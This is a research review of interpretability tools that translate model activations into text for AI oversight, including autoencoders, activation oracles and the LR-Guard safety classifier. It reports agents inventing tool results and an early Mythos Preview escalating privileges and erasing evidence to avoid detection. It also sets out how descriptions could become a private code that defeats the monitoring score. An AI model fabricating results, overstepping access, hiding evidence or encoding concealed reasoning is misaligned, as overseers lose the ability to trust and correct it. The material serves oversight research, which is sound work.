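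Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they asked whether a misleading mark beside a wrong option had caused a model's mistake. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe results show that this is not always true, so in some cases the translation must lose the information.

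Other tests gave better results. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B essays by people with nine different first languages and asked it to name each writer's first language. They also asked it to identify the ages of bloggers and the periods of old books from their text. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the texts. The descriptions revealed information that the model used but could not easily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger text monitor might have found the same facts without access to the vectors.

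They also gave the model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The same check flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts. False records like these are hard to spot from the agent's final message, so detecting them is one of the more promising uses of the descriptions.

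### Asking a vector questions

An overseer often has a specific question, which the text an autoencoder produces may not address. LatentQA, an earlier method by Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations in which an instruction fixes some property of the replies. For instance, if a user has asked the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, the trainer already knows what a correct answer about the assistant's later activations should contain.

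Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles on a broader mix of tasks, which included LatentQA's questions, yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. They report that the oracles work on kinds of data they were not trained on, and match or beat the best earlier methods on auditing tests. The oracles could also recover secrets that researchers had trained into a model. A text monitor could not, because the secrets never appeared in the conversation.

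Asking an oracle a question makes its output more relevant but also gives it something to guess from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. If an overseer asks whether the model thought the user was Russian, a "yes" may reflect the question more than the vector. An autoencoder's output that includes "Russian" without prompting is stronger evidence, but it may also omit something important.

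Denamganaï compared the two methods on Gemma by giving an oracle one general request, "Describe this text." A monitor reading the oracle's answers closed 19% of the gap to a perfect score on the conversation test, somewhat less than with the autoencoder. The oracle did no better on the hints. The request was unfamiliar to the oracle and the layer was outside its training, so the result shows little about how well oracles answer specific questions. Denamganaï also cites AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, on which the best tools that only converse with a model beat tools that read its internals, including oracles.

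### Could the text become a private code?

Redwood Research's proposed rule for readable points excludes designs that turn latent vectors into long blocks of text and back. In Redwood's example, an autoencoder does this with a model's top-layer activations at every reasoning step, and the developer then trains the whole system to get correct answers. The rule excludes this design even though it might seem as easy to monitor as an ordinary chain of thought, since every step passes through English words.

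However, if the blocks of text are long enough to rebuild the vectors almost perfectly, the system does the same computation as one that passes the vectors directly, and the developer could remove the text to save time. Redwood Research argues that the words may lose their usual meanings because training has optimised them to carry vectors. It therefore classifies the design as high in opaque serial depth.

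Denamganaï gives a short proof of why the reconstruction score can't detect this. Let *V* be the verbaliser, *R* the reconstructor and *σ* any consistent exchange of one text for another, such as swapping "reward" and "penalty" everywhere. Suppose the verbaliser applies *σ* to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. The rebuilt vector is then

*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)).

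The score stays exactly the same, but a person reading the text would believe the opposite of what it stands for.

Today's autoencoders are under less pressure to turn their text into a code than Redwood's design is, because the model they describe never reads the descriptions. Their text is also too short to copy a vector almost perfectly. A description of 500 tokens, at 17 bits per token, can carry at most about 8,500 bits, while a vector of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 64,000. But in early experiments without the warm-up on summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some descriptions turn into garbled text as the reconstruction score rose. They expect that enough further training would produce a code.

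The best way to answer the objection is to alter the text in ways that would break a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, and the gap between original and altered descriptions didn't grow during training. If the descriptions were a code that depended on particular words or their order, the scores should have fallen further.

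Another check is to give the text to a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the model that wrote it. Denamganaï had Gemma's reconstructor interpret descriptions of Qwen's activations, and it separated true from false accounts about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. When the two reconstructors were given descriptions of Gemma's activations, Gemma's did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's with the original wording of the true accounts. Qwen's did better when that wording was paraphrased, and Denamganaï could not explain why. One of the two pairs may therefore have developed some private conventions, but these don't explain why both pairs did poorly at telling true accounts from false ones.

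Causal tests go further by checking whether editing the description changes the model's output as a reader would expect. Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd.

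That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, and did so more effectively than a random change to the activation. This is evidence that the words in the description carry their plain meaning. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

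These tests apply to one autoencoder at one stage of training, so a developer would have to repeat them after further training.

### A safety classifier that explains itself afterwards

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) translate vectors back into text in a working safety tool, LR-Guard, which decides whether a user's prompt is safe for another AI model to answer. LR-Guard learned from a slower classifier that writes out the best case that the prompt is harmless, the best case that it is harmful, and then a comparison of the two.

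LR-Guard replaces these passages with 32 latent tokens, eight for each case and 16 for the comparison. It processes them all in one forward pass, gives its verdict and lists the words that make an unsafe prompt unsafe. If someone asks for its reasoning, a second component writes out the passages from the stored activations.

This makes LR-Guard much faster. When it handles one prompt at a time, it reaches a verdict in about half a second, compared with 9.8 seconds for the classifier it learned from. Producing the written reasoning as well brings the total to 2.8 seconds. LR-Guard matched or beat that classifier's accuracy in most tests. An operator could therefore check every prompt quickly and request explanations only for disputed cases.

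One person checked 100 sets of reconstructed passages against the teacher's originals. The reconstruction preserved the case for safety in 89% of the sets, the case for harm in 95% and the comparison of the two in 84%. It preserved all three in 72%. The conclusion of the reconstructed comparison matched LR-Guard's verdict in 85%.

These figures show that LR-Guard can imitate its teacher's reasoning, but not that the passages explain its own decisions. The training target was the teacher's text, and the component that writes the passages can draw on the user's prompt as well as the latent tokens. It could therefore write a sensible analysis from the prompt even if the latent tokens held only a leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe". In the 15% of cases where the passage's conclusion disagreed with LR-Guard's verdict, the passage can't be an accurate account of the decision.

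Islam and colleagues tested whether the latent tokens affect the verdict by replacing their activations with those from a different prompt of similar length. When the other prompt had the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the right answer, so the tokens do influence the decision. When the other prompt had the same label, confidence in the right answer rose on average, even though the new activations came from reasoning about a different request. This suggests that much of the tokens' influence is a general signal of safety or danger rather than reasoning specific to the prompt. Confidence may have risen because the replacements all came from correctly classified examples.

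The same swap could test the explanations. Someone could keep the prompt, insert the latent tokens from another prompt and read the reconstructed passages. If the passages still gave the usual analysis, they would be coming from the prompt. Someone could also train a component to write the passages without seeing the latent tokens, and measure how much worse it does. Islam and colleagues report neither test. Until someone runs them, the passages should be treated as a plausible analysis of the prompt, like the tidy but wrong equations that SIM-CoT's decoder sometimes produced. A disagreement between a passage and the verdict could still be a useful reason for a person to look at the case.

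### Cost and use on large models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B to a score of 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, not counting the initial training on summaries. Using it also takes a lot of computation, because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Agents that work for hours produce far more than 10,000 tokens.

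Developers can avoid some of this work by reusing an autoencoder or by describing several tokens at once. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model reconstructs activations almost as well on lightly modified versions of that model. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. This made invented results easier to detect until the stretch grew longer than the invention. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the evidence for the word was concentrated at the start of the model's reply. Averaging could therefore hide a decision that shows up at only a few tokens.

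Anthropic has used autoencoders on its largest models before release. Besides the cases from Opus 4.6, Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's descriptions explained the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Opus 4.8, autoencoder descriptions pointed to reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In these cases, the autoencoders gave investigators leads that the model's own text did not contain.

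The descriptions missed hints and confused similar accounts in the tests with known answers, but those tests mostly used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larger autoencoders may do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did best on four of their five tests despite having the lowest reconstruction score, though differences between the models make the comparison uncertain. They trained their autoencoders on models that reason in text, so an autoencoder for Coconut's continuous thoughts or HybridAgent's latent steps would need its own tests, with planted facts that the tester knows are in the vectors.
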